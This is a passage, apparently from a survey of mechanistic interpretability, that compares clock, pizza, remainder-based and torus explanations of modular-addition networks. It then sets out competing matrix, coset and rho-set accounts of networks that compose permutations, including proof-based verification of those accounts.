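If the score depends only on the gap between $a$ and $b$, pairs with the same gap get similar scores and $q$ is near 0. The network with fixed attention had a $q$ of 0.17, and the other had 0.85. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the embeddings to three circles, the fixed-attention network's accuracy fell to 91.4%, while the other's stayed at 100%.

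They also trained networks with attention partway between fixed and learned. As attention became freer, the networks switched fairly abruptly from pizza to clock, and wider networks needed freer attention to switch. One very wide network, however, came out as a pizza on both measurements even with fully learned attention.

The clock and pizza formulas are harder to tell apart than the measurements suggest. Averaged over all pairs and answers, each explains $8/\pi^2$, or 81%, of the other's variance. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, got the same figure from synthetic scores and concluded that explained variance alone cannot distinguish the formulas. They instead measured how much more variance the two formulas explain together than the clock formula explains alone. Adding the pizza formula explained 19 percentage points more for synthetic pizza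 scores, but at most 0.12 percentage points more for their trained networks.

Even when one formula clearly fits a network's logits better than another, the fit does not show how the network computed them. The transformer that Yip and colleagues analyzed had fixed attention, so it could only average its inputs, yet the clock formula fitted its logits better than the pizza formula did.

### Remainders and approximate cosets

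*The Clock and the Pizza* left the impression that even a simple task has several solutions. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, by Gavin McCracken, Gabriela Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, reached the opposite conclusion by starting from single neurons. In the first layer of every design they tested, the input to nearly every neuron was close to one wave in $a$ plus one wave in $b$, both of the same frequency. With $A$ and $B$ for the angles of the two hours at that frequency, the input is roughly

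$$\cos(A+\varphi_1) + \cos(B+\varphi_2),$$

where $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$ are the neuron's own phases. Its output weights follow a wave shifted by $\varphi_1+\varphi_2$, so they favour one answer and others that the wave treats as similar. On this account, the products of waves that Nanda and colleagues saw in the activations mostly arise in the ReLU rather than in the attention, and neurons from clock and pizza networks look much the same.

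McCracken and colleagues describe the whole network with the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which is about recovering a number from its remainders. Suppose a number from 0 to 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The second condition allows 10, 23, 36, 49, 62, 75 and 88. Their remainders after division by 7 are 3, 2, 1, 0, 6, 5 and 4, so the number must be 10. The theorem guarantees exactly one solution from 0 up to, but not including, the product of the divisors, here 7 × 13 = 91, whenever the divisors have no common factor.

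Sums can be split up in the same way. We can add 50 and 51 modulo 91 by adding their remainders modulo 7 (1 + 2 = 3) and modulo 13 (11 + 12 = 23, which leaves 10). The correct answer, 10, has remainder 3 modulo 7 and remainder 10 modulo 13. The numbers that share a given remainder form a coset, a set of evenly spaced numbers, and the answer is the only number from 0 to 90 in both cosets.

On a 12-hour clock, the frequency-4 wave equals 1 at hours 0, 3, 6 and 9 and −0.5 everywhere else, so a neuron tuned to it can detect the coset made up of multiples of 3. The frequency-5 wave equals 1 only at hour 0, because 5 and 12 have no common factor greater than 1. It equals 0.87 at hours 5 and 7, and 0.5 at hours 2 and 10. These five hours are neighbours if one moves round the clock in steps of five: 2, 7, 0, 5, 10. McCracken and colleagues call such a run an approximate coset.

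A clock with a prime number of hours has no useful exact cosets, so networks trained on one have to rely on approximate ones. In the 113-hour network, each key frequency gives higher scores to its own run of answers, and the right answer stands out because it is near the middle of every run. This is the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem, in which the answer is the number with the highest total score rather than the number that is in every block.

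The approximation is loose. On the 113-hour clock, a frequency-14 wave is positive at 57 hours, so its approximate coset covers half the clock. Fixing an exact remainder modulo 13 would select only about one number in 13. McCracken and colleagues prove that their simple neurons fire only on approximate cosets, but they concede in an appendix that any sinusoid satisfies the definition. The theorem therefore adds little evidence beyond the finding that so many neurons are sinusoids.

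### Why a few frequencies are enough

The comparison with remainders leads to a prediction about how many frequencies a network needs. Each added frequency gives low scores to a good share of the wrong answers that earlier frequencies did not rule out. If each one rules out a similar share, the number of frequencies needed to rule out all $n - 1$ wrong answers grows like the logarithm of $n$.

McCracken and colleagues work this out for $m$ frequencies chosen at random, each contributing a perfect cosine of the same size. With probability at least $\rho$, the right answer beats every wrong one by more than $\delta m$, provided that

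$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2 - 2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}.$$

For an even chance of a margin of about $0.16m$, the condition reduces to $m > \ln n$. A 113-hour clock then needs five frequencies, the number Nanda and colleagues found, and a 4,999-hour clock needs nine. The match at 113 is partly luck, because the derivation uses rough approximations and other choices of $\rho$ and $\delta$ give other numbers. The prediction that the number of frequencies grows logarithmically with $n$ is more reliable.

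To test it, McCracken and colleagues trained MLPs on clocks with 3 to 4,999 hours, and transformers on clocks with up to 4,013. The hour counts included primes, powers of two and numbers with many factors. Logarithmic curves closely fitted the number of frequencies in all three designs: MLPs, transformers with fixed attention and transformers with learned attention.

They also varied depth from one to four layers, with ten training runs at each combination of learning rate and weight decay. Most of these networks kept perfect accuracy when the neurons were replaced with fitted waves. Sums of single waves were enough in MLPs of every depth, but transformer layers after the first also needed waves in $a + b$, as expected under the clock account.

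Networks with one-hot inputs, no trainable embedding and a single hidden layer break the pattern by learning about $n/2$ frequencies, nearly all that exist. Adding an embedding or another layer reduces this to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why. The finding narrows but does not solve the puzzle left by the maximum-margin theorem of Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, which requires every frequency to appear.

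If networks approximate the Chinese Remainder Theorem, we might expect them to favour exact cosets where these exist, but the evidence is mixed. Modulo 66, all the designs favoured frequencies that share a factor with 66. Modulo 91, the frequencies were spread evenly across 100,000 training runs, as they were modulo the prime 89. A description in terms of waves, which doesn't involve remainders, fits the even spread equally well.

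### The shape of a group of neurons

In December 2025, several of the same researchers compared the networks by shape in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025). They again used a 59-hour clock, sorted the first-layer neurons by main frequency, and treated each group as one object. Each pair of hours gives every neuron in a group an input, and these inputs are the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. The 3,481 pairs form a cloud of points.

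Principal component analysis finds the direction in which such a cloud varies most, then the perpendicular direction in which it varies next most, and so on. If the first two directions account for nearly all the variance, the cloud is essentially flat.

Sorting by frequency first avoids mistaking an artifact of the plot for a separate algorithm. Zhong and colleagues applied principal components to whole embeddings, and only 34% of their one-layer networks passed their test for circles. Others gave lines or looping curves, which Zhong and colleagues took as signs of further algorithms. McCracken and colleagues showed that such curves can arise from the choice of components to plot. In a 91-hour network, plotting a component of frequency 35 against one of frequency 8 gave a tangle, while plotting components with matching frequencies gave circles. Mismatched frequencies don't explain why so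 few networks passed the test, though, because it scored each component separately and would have passed a network whose components were pure waves of different frequencies.

The shape of a sorted group depends on the phases of its neurons. If each neuron shifts the waves of $a$ and $b$ by the same phase $\varphi$, its input is

$$(\cos A + \cos B)\cos\varphi - (\sin A + \sin B)\sin\varphi.$$

Every neuron in the group then depends on the same two quantities, $\cos A + \cos B$ and $\sin A + \sin B$. These are twice the coordinates of the midpoint, so the cloud fills a disc, as in the pizza account. If the two phases vary independently, the neurons depend on four quantities, $\cos A$, $\sin A$, $\cos B$ and $\sin B$. These describe two independent circles, so the cloud forms a torus, the surface of a doughnut.

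Betti numbers distinguish such shapes by counting their holes. The first counts separate pieces, the second counts loops that cannot shrink to a point, and the third counts enclosed hollows. A disc has the numbers (1, 0, 0) and a circle has (1, 1, 0). A torus, the surface of a doughnut, has (1, 2, 1), because a loop can go round the ring or round the tube. To estimate these numbers from individual points, software joins points that are close together, gradually increases the distance within which it joins them, and counts the holes that persist.

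Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined the networks that Zhong and colleagues released as examples of the clock and pizza algorithms. Both networks gave a disc in the groups they plotted, with more than 99% of the variance in two components. An MLP that added the two embeddings also gave a disc. Only an MLP that received the embeddings side by side gave a torus, with about a quarter of the variance in each of four components. Betti numbers from 100 training runs of each design, at depths of one, two and three layers, mostly agreed with these results.

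A pure clock would already have the angle of the sum at this point, so its cloud would be a circle. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not occur naturally. They argue that all the networks turn a torus into a circle, and that those whose clouds are discs flatten the torus first.

The torus also explains how a network can look like a clock without adding angles first. With separate phases $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$, the weakening factor for one neuron is

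$$\Big|2\cos\tfrac{A-B+\varphi_1-\varphi_2}{2}\Big|.$$

Each neuron is weak for different pairs, so the average over many neurons is the same for every pair. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a ReLU network with independent random phases gives the right answer with probability tending to 1 as it gets wider. The networks that Sager and colleagues trained also received their inputs side by side, and had a distance irrelevance of at least 0.976. That rules out a pizza at the logits, but either a torus or a clock would produce it.

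### Different level or wrong reading

The claim that clock and pizza networks are the same needs qualification. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained 703 networks of each design and recorded which pair of hours activated each neuron most. By their measure, the distributions for networks with learned and fixed attention differed by only about 0.02 to 0.03, while both differed from the distribution for torus networks by at least 0.17. The small difference was still statistically significant. On gradient symmetricity, the two kinds of attention differed by 0.78, which the researchers label "very strong" in their table.

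They also found that some neurons in networks with learned attention receive a wave in $a + b$ in addition to the usual separate waves. Attention therefore does some of the multiplying described in the clock account. Such a component could matter more than its share of the variance suggests, because the main signal almost vanishes for nearly opposite hours, and the remaining 1% of the variance may then determine the answer. This might explain why Zhong's clock network kept perfect accuracy with three circles while the pizza network did not, though nobody has shown this directly.

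McCracken and colleagues treat the dispute as one about levels of abstraction. Earlier researchers used "algorithm" to mean what a circuit does at one frequency, but McCracken and colleagues use it to mean the whole network's strategy. They compare it to breadth-first search, a standard way of exploring a graph, which is the same algorithm whether a programmer stores the nodes waiting to be visited in a queue or a linked list. On this view, the network's algorithm is to combine votes from a few frequencies, and averaging points and adding angles are two ways to obtain those votes.

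That defence works for the pizza, which is a more detailed account of the same process, but it works less well for the clock. Zhong and colleagues made a claim about what a particular network has computed by the time attention finishes, and the disc in that network contradicts the claim at that same level. The clock is still a good approximation as a formula for the logits.

No general definition will settle when two procedures count as different algorithms. In *When are two algorithms the same?*, Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue that no precise equivalence relation captures the idea, partly because reasonable people disagree about particular cases. A 2025 work with the same main title notes that matching outputs is too loose a test and matching code too strict, and proposes measuring a distance between programs instead.

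*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) offers a graded test of whether two interpretations are equivalent, meaning that every network that implements one also implements the other. Sun and Toneva estimate this by comparing internal activations across many variants of each network. They tried the test on six hand-written procedures for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. The four procedures that sort the list had an average similarity of 0.43 to one another, but only 0.01 to the two that count. One could reasonably call these six algorithms or two. Sun and Toneva accept that the answer depends on the level of abstraction one chooses, and report that attempts to define sameness without choosing a level lead to absurd results.

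For someone reading a network, it is more useful to ask what each description predicts and what it leaves out:

| Description | What it predicts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Clock | The right answer's score does not depend on the gap between the inputs | How the network multiplies waves |
| Pizza | Scores weaken for nearly opposite inputs | Smaller waves that strengthen those scores |
| Approximate remainders | The number of frequencies grows like $\ln n$, for prime and composite clocks alike | How a neuron combines its two inputs |
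| Disc or torus | Each frequency needs two or four directions in the first layer | Components with little variance, and how later layers use the shape |

The description in terms of remainders is the shortest and covers the most networks. Unlike the pizza formula, though, it would not help an engineer find the inputs on which a particular network is weakest.

Some successful predictions do not favour any one of these descriptions. *Attacking the Representation Manifold* reports on small changes to the embeddings that were chosen to make modular-addition networks fail. The effective changes were concentrated at the frequencies each network used, and an attack that worked on one network tended to work on others with the same frequencies. These results support the torus-to-circle account that motivated the experiment, but anyone who knew the frequencies could have predicted them. Pairs of nearly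 opposite hours are a better test, because the clock formula predicts a full-strength score for them and the pizza formula predicts a score near zero.

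## Reading networks that compose permutations and other groups

All the accounts of modular addition rely on the fact that $a + b$ equals $b + a$. With shuffles, however, the order can change the result. If three objects are in the row 1 2 3, swapping the outer two gives 3 2 1, and then swapping the first two gives 2 3 1. Making the same swaps in the opposite order gives 2 1 3 and then 3 1 2.

Several teams have trained small networks to take two shuffles and output the single shuffle that has the same combined effect. Three of them studied nearly identical networks and explained them in three different ways. The third team also found a way to measure how much an explanation accounts for, which was missing from the dispute over clocks and pizzas.

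Ordinary Fourier analysis is little help with shuffles. A wave suits addition because it turns adding hours on a clock into multiplying complex numbers, but complex numbers have the same product in either order. A wave that did this for shuffles would have to give the same value to 2 3 1 and 3 1 2, which come from making the same two swaps in opposite orders. Matrices avoid this problem because their product usually depends on the order.

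### Six shuffles as matrices

Three objects have six shuffles, which we name by the row each makes from 1 2 3: 123, 213, 321, 132, 231 and 312. We write $xy$ for "do $y$, then $x$", so the example above is 213 · 321 = 231.

These shuffles form a group, which is a set with a rule for combining any two elements to give an element of the set. The rule must be associative, so that $(xy)z = x(yz)$. One element, the identity (here 123), must change nothing, and every element must have an inverse that undoes it. This group is called $S_3$, and the 120 shuffles of five cards form the group $S_5$.

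A group representation assigns a matrix $\rho(x)$ to each element so that $\rho(xy) = \rho(x)\rho(y)$. One way to get such matrices for $S_3$ is to write each shuffle as a 3-by-3 matrix that rearranges the entries of a vector. But every shuffle leaves $(1,1,1)$ unchanged, so this group representation splits into a one-dimensional part and a two-dimensional part. One that cannot split any further is an irreducible representation, or irrep. $S_3$ has three:

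- The trivial irrep, of dimension 1, assigns the number 1 to every shuffle.
- The sign irrep, also of dimension 1, assigns +1 to shuffles made of an even number of swaps (123, 231 and 312) and −1 to the other three.
- The triangle irrep has dimension 2. Put the three places in the row at the corners of an equilateral triangle. A swap reflects the triangle, while 231 and 312 rotate it by a third of a turn.

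With the third place at the top of the triangle, the example becomes

$$\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}-1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}}_{\rho(213)}\;\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\\-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}&-\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}}_{\rho(321)}=\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}-\tfrac12&\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\\-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}&-\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}}_{\rho(231)}.$$

Two reflections have made a rotation. In the opposite order they make the opposite rotation.

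The irreps replace the frequencies of ordinary Fourier analysis. Their matrices have 1 + 1 + 4 = 6 entries in total, and each entry is a function on the six shuffles. Any list of six numbers, one per shuffle, is a weighted sum of these six functions, and the group Fourier transform computes the weights.

To score a candidate answer $z$, we can compute the trace of $\rho(x)\rho(y)\rho(z)^{-1}$, which is the sum of its diagonal entries. If $z$ is the right answer, the three matrices multiply to the identity matrix, which has trace 2. If $z$ is wrong, they give the matrix of some other shuffle. A reflection has trace 0, and a rotation by a third of a turn has trace $2\cos 120° = -1$. For 213 · 321, the scores are:

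| Candidate | Triangle | Sign | 2 × triangle + sign + trivial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 231 (right) | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| 123 and 312 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 213, 321 and 132 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

For permutations of three objects, if we weight each irrep's score by its dimension and add them up, every wrong answer scores exactly zero. A network doesn't need all the irreps, because the two-dimensional one, which represents the permutations as symmetries of a triangle, gives the right answer the highest score on its own. The sign irrep isn't enough by itself, because it gives the right answer and two wrong ones the same score.

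### Multiplying matrices

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that networks compute these traces. On their account, the embeddings look up $\rho(x)$ and $\rho(y)$, the ReLU layer multiplies them, and the output weights take the trace of the product with $\rho(z)^{-1}$ for each candidate answer $z$. Fourier multiplication on a clock is a special case. Each frequency gives an irrep of 2-by-2 rotation matrices, with trace $2\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which is the clock formula up to a factor of 2.

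The main network studied composes shuffles of five cards. It has a single hidden layer of 128 ReLU neurons and separate embeddings for the two inputs. The group of these shuffles, $S_5$, has seven irreps, of dimensions 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. The network used two of them, the sign irrep and the standard irrep, which is a four-dimensional counterpart of the triangle. Each embedding had rank 17 out of a possible 120, with one direction for the sign and sixteen for the entries of a 4-by-4 matrix. Seven neurons dealt only with the sign irrep, 119 dealt only with the standard irrep, and two never fired.

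The traces of these two irreps explained 84.8% of the variance of the logits. When Chughtai and colleagues removed the part of the neurons' output that encodes $\rho(xy)$ for the standard irrep, the loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, compared with 4.79 for random guessing. Removing the parts that encode $\rho(x)$ and $\rho(y)$ separately made no difference.

These results show what the network computes more clearly than how it computes it. The logits are weighted sums of the neurons' outputs, so if the logits are close to traces of $\rho(xy)\rho(z)^{-1}$, the entries of $\rho(xy)$ must be present in the neurons, however the network computed them. Only 11.3% of the variance of the standard neurons came from $\rho(xy)$. Chughtai and colleagues worked out how ReLUs could do the multiplication only for one-dimensional irreps, where the matrices are single numbers.

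They also tested universality by training MLPs and transformers on seven groups, with four runs for each combination. They found irreps in every network, but the irreps varied from run to run. Over 50 runs on $S_5$, the sign and standard irreps were the most common, and no network learned the six-dimensional one. Chughtai and colleagues call this weak universality, because the networks share a family of solutions but not a particular member of it. They were puzzled that the networks learned the other four-dimensional irrep of $S_5$, which is the standard one multiplied by the sign, much less often than the standard one.

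### Checking cosets

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment and reproduced most of the measurements, but found no evidence of matrix multiplication beyond the sign irrep. While looking through individual neurons, they noticed one whose activation was almost the same for every permutation in a coset of a 20-element subgroup. They then found similar patterns in most of the neurons.

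A subgroup is a smaller group inside a group. In $S_3$, the shuffles 123 and 213 form one, because both leave object 3 in third place. Following each with 321 gives 321 and 312, which both put object 3 in first place. Following each with 132 gives 132 and 231, which both put it in second place. These three pairs are the left cosets of the subgroup, and they sort shuffles by where object 3 ends up. Doing the extra shuffle first gives the right cosets, which sort shuffles by which object ends up in third place. On a clock the left and right cosets are the same. Shuffles have many exact cosets, while clocks with a prime number of hours have only approximate ones.

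The sign circuit is the simplest example. The sign of a permutation is 1 if it is even and −1 if it is odd. One neuron receives the sign of $y$ minus the sign of $x$, which is 0 if the signs match, 2 if $x$ is odd and $y$ even, and −2 if $x$ is even and $y$ odd. The ReLU turns −2 into 0. If the neuron fires, the product is odd, but if it outputs 0, the product could be even or odd. A second neuron with the weights reversed detects the other odd case, where $x$ is even and $y$ odd.

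Other neurons detect where a card ends up. For example, one neuron might detect whether the combined shuffle puts card 3 in first place. Shuffle $y$ happens first and moves card 3 to some place. Shuffle $x$ then moves the card in some place to the front. If the two places are the same, card 3 ends up first and the neuron's two inputs cancel exactly. Otherwise their sum is either positive, which makes the neuron fire, or negative, which the ReLU cuts to zero. A firing neuron therefore rules out the answers with card 3 in front, and the output weights lower their scores. There are 25 combinations of card and place. Each has several neurons, which together catch the cases a single neuron misses, and the 25 results identify the shuffle.

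Stander and colleagues tested this account with interventions on 128 networks:

| Intervention | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 99.99% |
| Swap the left and right embeddings | 1% |
| Reverse the sign of one neuron input | 0% |
| Reverse the signs of both | 100% |
| Replace the ReLU with the absolute value | 100%, with lower loss |

The last result is the most striking, because damaging a network rarely improves it. It makes sense under the coset account, since the absolute value also lets a neuron fire where the ReLU outputs zero. Stander and colleagues argue that the matrix account does not predict it.

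They also explain why the matrix account seemed to fit so well. For shuffles of five cards, the trace of the standard irrep for $xyz^{-1}$ is the number of cards that $xy$ and $z$ send to the same place, minus one. Likewise, in the table for $S_3$, the right answer matches itself on all three objects and scores 2, candidates that match it on one object score 0, and those that match it on none score −1. A network that counted shared cosets would therefore produce logits that look like traces without multiplying any matrices.

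### Vectors that the shuffles permute

The third account comes from Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*. They looked at which combinations of an irrep's entries each neuron uses, and found in the weights a finite set of vectors that the irrep's matrices permute, which they call a ρ-set. For the triangle irrep, the three corners form a ρ-set, because every reflection or rotation in $S_3$ moves corners to corners. For the standard irrep of $S_5$, five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions form one. Vectors they extracted from a network trained on shuffles of four cards formed a tetrahedron.

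Let $B$ be the ρ-set and $a$ a fixed vector. Each irrep in the network then contributes the score

$$f(z\mid x,y) = -\sum_{b,\,b'\in B} \big(b^\top\rho(z)\,b'\big)\;\mathrm{ReLU}\big(b^\top\rho(x)\,a - a^\top\rho(y)\,b'\big).$$

There is at least one neuron for every ordered pair of vectors $b$ and $b'$. Its input from $y$ depends on where $y$ moves $b'$, and its input from $x$ depends on where $b$ was before $x$ moved it. The neuron subtracts one position from the other, measuring both along the direction $a$. If the combined shuffle moves $b'$ to $b$, the positions are the same and the inputs cancel to zero, as Stander and colleagues observed. If the neuron fires, its output weights most strongly penalise the candidates that would move $b'$ to $b$.

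To see why the right answer wins, let $u = x^{-1}zy^{-1}$, which is the identity exactly when $z = xy$. Because the irrep only rearranges the vectors in $B$, we can relabel them and rewrite the score as

$$f = -\sum_{b,\,b'\in B} \big(b^\top\rho(u)\,b'\big)\;\mathrm{ReLU}\big(a^\top(b-b')\big).$$

The inputs and the candidate now matter only through $u$. Call $a^\top b$ the height of corner $b$. For the triangle, the formula simplifies to a constant minus 1.5 times the total height that $u$ adds to the corners it raises. The identity raises no corners, so nothing is subtracted. If the three heights all differ, any other shuffle raises at least one corner, because it rearranges the same three heights.

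Suppose the three corners have heights 1, 0 and −1. For 213 · 321, the right answer, 231, scores 2. The answers 321 and 132 score 0.5, and the remaining three score −1. These scores differ from the traces, which were 0 for every candidate that is a single swap. But averaging the scores over all six ways of assigning the heights to the corners gives exactly the traces, 2, 0 and −1. A network that contains several such circuits with different vectors $a$ can therefore look very much like one that computes traces.

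The formula also explains the results of the interventions. Reversing the signs of both inputs replaces $a$ with $-a$, and the right answer still scores highest. Using the absolute value adds the circuits for $a$ and $-a$, which both favour the right answer. So the results in the table above fit the coset account but do not rule out other accounts. Wu and colleagues ran the same interventions on a network whose structure they knew to be incompatible with the coset account, and the results went in the same direction.

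Both earlier teams had described individual neurons correctly. Wu and colleagues prove that a neuron's weights have the ρ-set form if and only if they use a single irrep and are constant on the cosets of some subgroup. The earlier accounts did not explain how a neuron's input weights relate to its output weights, or how neurons relate to one another. An earlier version of the work, *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024), contrasts the accounts geometrically. In the coset account, each neuron filters out some wrong answers. In the ρ-set account, the neurons jointly define a flat boundary that separates the identity matrix from the matrices of all the wrong answers.

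The size of the ρ-sets explains why networks learn one of the two four-dimensional irreps more often than the other. The smallest ρ-set for the standard irrep has 5 vectors, so a complete circuit needs 5 × 5 = 25 neurons. For the standard irrep multiplied by the sign, the smallest has 10 vectors, so the circuit needs 100 neurons. Ranking the irreps of $S_5$ by the size of their smallest ρ-set, rather than by dimension, gives the order of how often networks learn them.

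### Proofs as a test of explanations

To compare the accounts, Wu and colleagues turned them into compact proofs. Yip and colleagues had used this method on a single layer of a modular-addition network, but here the proofs cover the accuracy of the whole network. A program called a verifier takes the weights and an interpretation of them, and returns a lower bound on the network's accuracy. The bound must hold even if the interpretation is wrong, so a poor interpretation can only make the bound lower or slower to compute.

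Two trivial verifiers mark the extremes. One always returns 0%, which takes no time and is never wrong. The other runs the network on all 14,400 pairs of shuffles and returns the exact accuracy, which needs no understanding at all. An interpretation is useful to the extent that it gives a high guarantee in less time than checking everything. The verifier works in four steps:

1. Use the interpretation to build an idealised network that follows the formula exactly.
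2. Find the margin by which the right answer wins in the idealised network.
3. Calculate a limit on how far the real network's scores can be from the idealised ones.
4. Count the input pairs for which the margin is larger than this limit. The real network must answer these correctly.

The ρ-set formula saves time in the second step. The idealised scores depend only on $u$, so changing the inputs only changes which candidate gets which score. Running the idealised network on one pair therefore gives the margin for all 14,400 pairs. For a hidden layer of fixed width, the verifier's running time grows with the square of the group's size, while the time to check every pair grows with the cube.

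Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on $S_5$. Checking every pair of inputs took 2.20 seconds on average, and the ρ-set verifier took 0.75 seconds. The verifier guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks. The shorter time shows that the interpretation captures enough of those 45 networks to replace most of the checking.

The verifier that Wu and colleagues built from the coset account guaranteed 0% accuracy for every network. Its idealised networks gave the right answer a positive margin, but the limit on the error was far larger than that margin. The coset account specifies which shuffles should have equal weights but not what those weights should be, so the verifier had to assume the worst case. They got no useful guarantee from the matrix account either, because it treats the ReLU step as a black box.

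A guarantee of 0% does not refute an account. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that turning an informal explanation into a proof involves choices, and that some of theirs may have been too pessimistic. A high guarantee is much stronger evidence, because a misreading of the weights cannot produce one. Roughly the opposite is true of interventions, where a failed prediction is strong evidence against an account but a successful one may fit several.

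### The networks without a good guarantee

The other 55 networks also compose shuffles correctly, since the average accuracy over all 100 rounded to 100%, but they don't match the formula closely enough for the proof to work.

In 45 of them, Wu and colleagues could see from the weights that the ρ-set account does not hold, and the verifier's guarantees were essentially zero. Some of the 45 used different vectors $a$ for different pairs $b$ and $b'$, so the relabelling in the derivation fails and the scores no longer depend on $u$ alone. These networks also had higher losses and larger weights, which suggests that training had found a worse solution. Others had no neurons for some of the pairs. Wu and colleagues speculate that these networks approximate the full sum with only some of its terms, much as the modular-addition networks approximate an integral with a limited number of neurons.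 The remaining ten networks fitted the account on inspection but had guarantees below 95%.

All 100 networks, including those that nobody can yet explain, have neurons that use a single irrep and are constant on cosets. Anyone who checked only for these properties would have concluded that they understood every network. The failed proofs showed that some networks were still unexplained, even though they have only one layer and the task has a complete mathematical theory.

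### Why training finds irreps

In June 2026, *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* showed that we should expect networks of this general design to learn irreps. Its main theorem is that, for every finite group, training drives each neuron to a single irrep (together with its complex conjugate, if that is different) with probability 1 over the random starting weights.

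The theorem also shows that training simplifies the neuron's weights within that irrep. For an irrep of dimension $d$, the Fourier transform of these weights is a $d$-by-$d$ matrix, and training reduces its rank, which could be as high as $d$, to one. The neuron's input weight for $x$ then has the form $p^\top\rho(x)q$ for fixed vectors $p$ and $q$. The matrix for the output weights also becomes proportional to the product of the two input matrices. On a clock, this reduces to the familiar rule that a neuron's output phase is the sum of its input phases. The weights in the ρ-set formula satisfy all these conditions, although Wu and colleagues found them by inspecting networks, not from a theory of training.

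The proof treats training as climbing an energy function and classifies every point where the climb could stop. It shows that points without a single irrep of rank one are either unstable or reachable only from a set of starting weights with probability zero.

The theorem makes several assumptions that do not hold for the networks above:

- The neurons square their input instead of applying a ReLU.
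- The training data contain every pair of elements, so the theorem doesn't explain how a network generalises to pairs it has not seen.
- Training moves in infinitely small steps and keeps each neuron's weight vectors at a fixed length.
- The network's outputs are small enough for a simpler loss to stand in for the usual one. The proof shows that the two give similar results over any fixed period of training if the outputs are small enough, but the neurons reach a single irrep only in the limit of infinite time.

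A later stage of training has to scale up the outputs. The proof that the network then answers every pair correctly covers only some of the groups in which the order of the elements being combined does not matter. For other groups, the evidence is experimental and includes a network that reached perfect accuracy on a group of 21 elements.

The theorem does not predict which irreps a network will learn. In an experiment on the shuffles of four cards, neurons learned larger irreps more often. Larger irreps have matrices with more entries, so they tend to start with a larger share of the random weights. By contrast, the ReLU networks of Chughtai and colleagues tended to learn the one-dimensional sign irrep and never learned the six-dimensional one. The theorem also does not require the vectors $p$ and $q$ to come from a finite set, so it does not predict ρ-sets or cosets.

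### Recovering an unknown group

An earlier theorem, from *Harmonics of Learning* (Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues, 2023), starts from what a network computes instead of how it was trained. It applies to networks that are invariant to a group, meaning that their output stays the same when an element of the group transforms the input. For example, a network that recognises a shape however it is rotated is invariant to rotations. The theorem is that, under certain conditions, the weights of such a network must contain the group's irreps.

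The theorem applies to networks in which transforming the input has the same effect on the output as applying the reverse transformation to the weights. If such a network is invariant, the transformed weights compute the same function as the original ones. The theorem also assumes that two sets of weights of the same size can compute the same function only if a unitary matrix, the complex counterpart of a rotation or reflection, turns one into the other. Each group element therefore corresponds to a unitary matrix. These matrices multiply in the same way as the group elements, so they form a group representation. The representation is irreducible if the weights do not leave part of their space unused. If the weights are also orthogonal to one another, they contain the whole group Fourier transform.

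An analyst can then read the group's multiplication table from the weights by multiplying the matrices for two elements and finding the element whose matrix is closest to the product. Marchetti and colleagues trained a network on pairs of signals that differed by an unknown group element, and recovered the correct table for each of the three groups they tried. One was the group of symmetries of a triangle, which is the group of six shuffles in another form. The method usually still worked when they added a fair amount of noise to the data.

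However, they built the network with weight matrices of the same sizes as the group's irreps, so the group was partly known in advance. The theorem also needs complex weights, which few networks have, and Marchetti and colleagues do not know whether it extends to attention. The theorem does not apply directly to networks that compose shuffles, because their output is supposed to change with the input.

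### How much mathematics an interpreter needs in advance

An interpreter who knows that a task is group composition can list all of the group's irreps before training begins. The 2026 theorem and the experiments on seven groups suggest that most of what they find in the neurons will be on that list. The same theory applies to clock arithmetic and card shuffles, which supports the view that a small set of ideas can cover many tasks.

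All three teams used the right theory, irreps, but they still disagreed about what the ReLUs do. The idea that resolved much of the disagreement, a set of vectors that a group permutes, was already standard mathematics under other names, but Wu and colleagues had to notice it in the weights. Working out how the neurons fit together was harder, and for nearly half of their networks nobody has done so yet.

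Researchers also have the list of irreps only because they chose tasks with a known group. A language model's training data don't identify a group. Text may have symmetries, such as the cycle of the months, but an interpreter has to find them before this theory applies. Even within group composition, these networks combine only two elements at a time, and a network that has to track a long sequence of permutations may need a different method.

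## Testing whether a pattern is used: arithmetic in large language models

A language model learns to predict the next token of ordinary text. That text includes sums, prices and dates, but the model is not trained on a single task from which researchers could work out its likely algorithm in advance. Familiar patterns such as waves and circles still appear in these models. Researchers cannot check a pattern against every possible input, as they could in the small networks, so they need other ways to test whether a model uses the pattern or merely contains it.

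### Waves for ordinary addition

Waves can help with ordinary addition because parts of the answer repeat, even though the sum itself does not wrap around like a clock. The last digit repeats every ten numbers, and odd and even numbers alternate, so waves with periods of 10 and 2 can keep track of these patterns.

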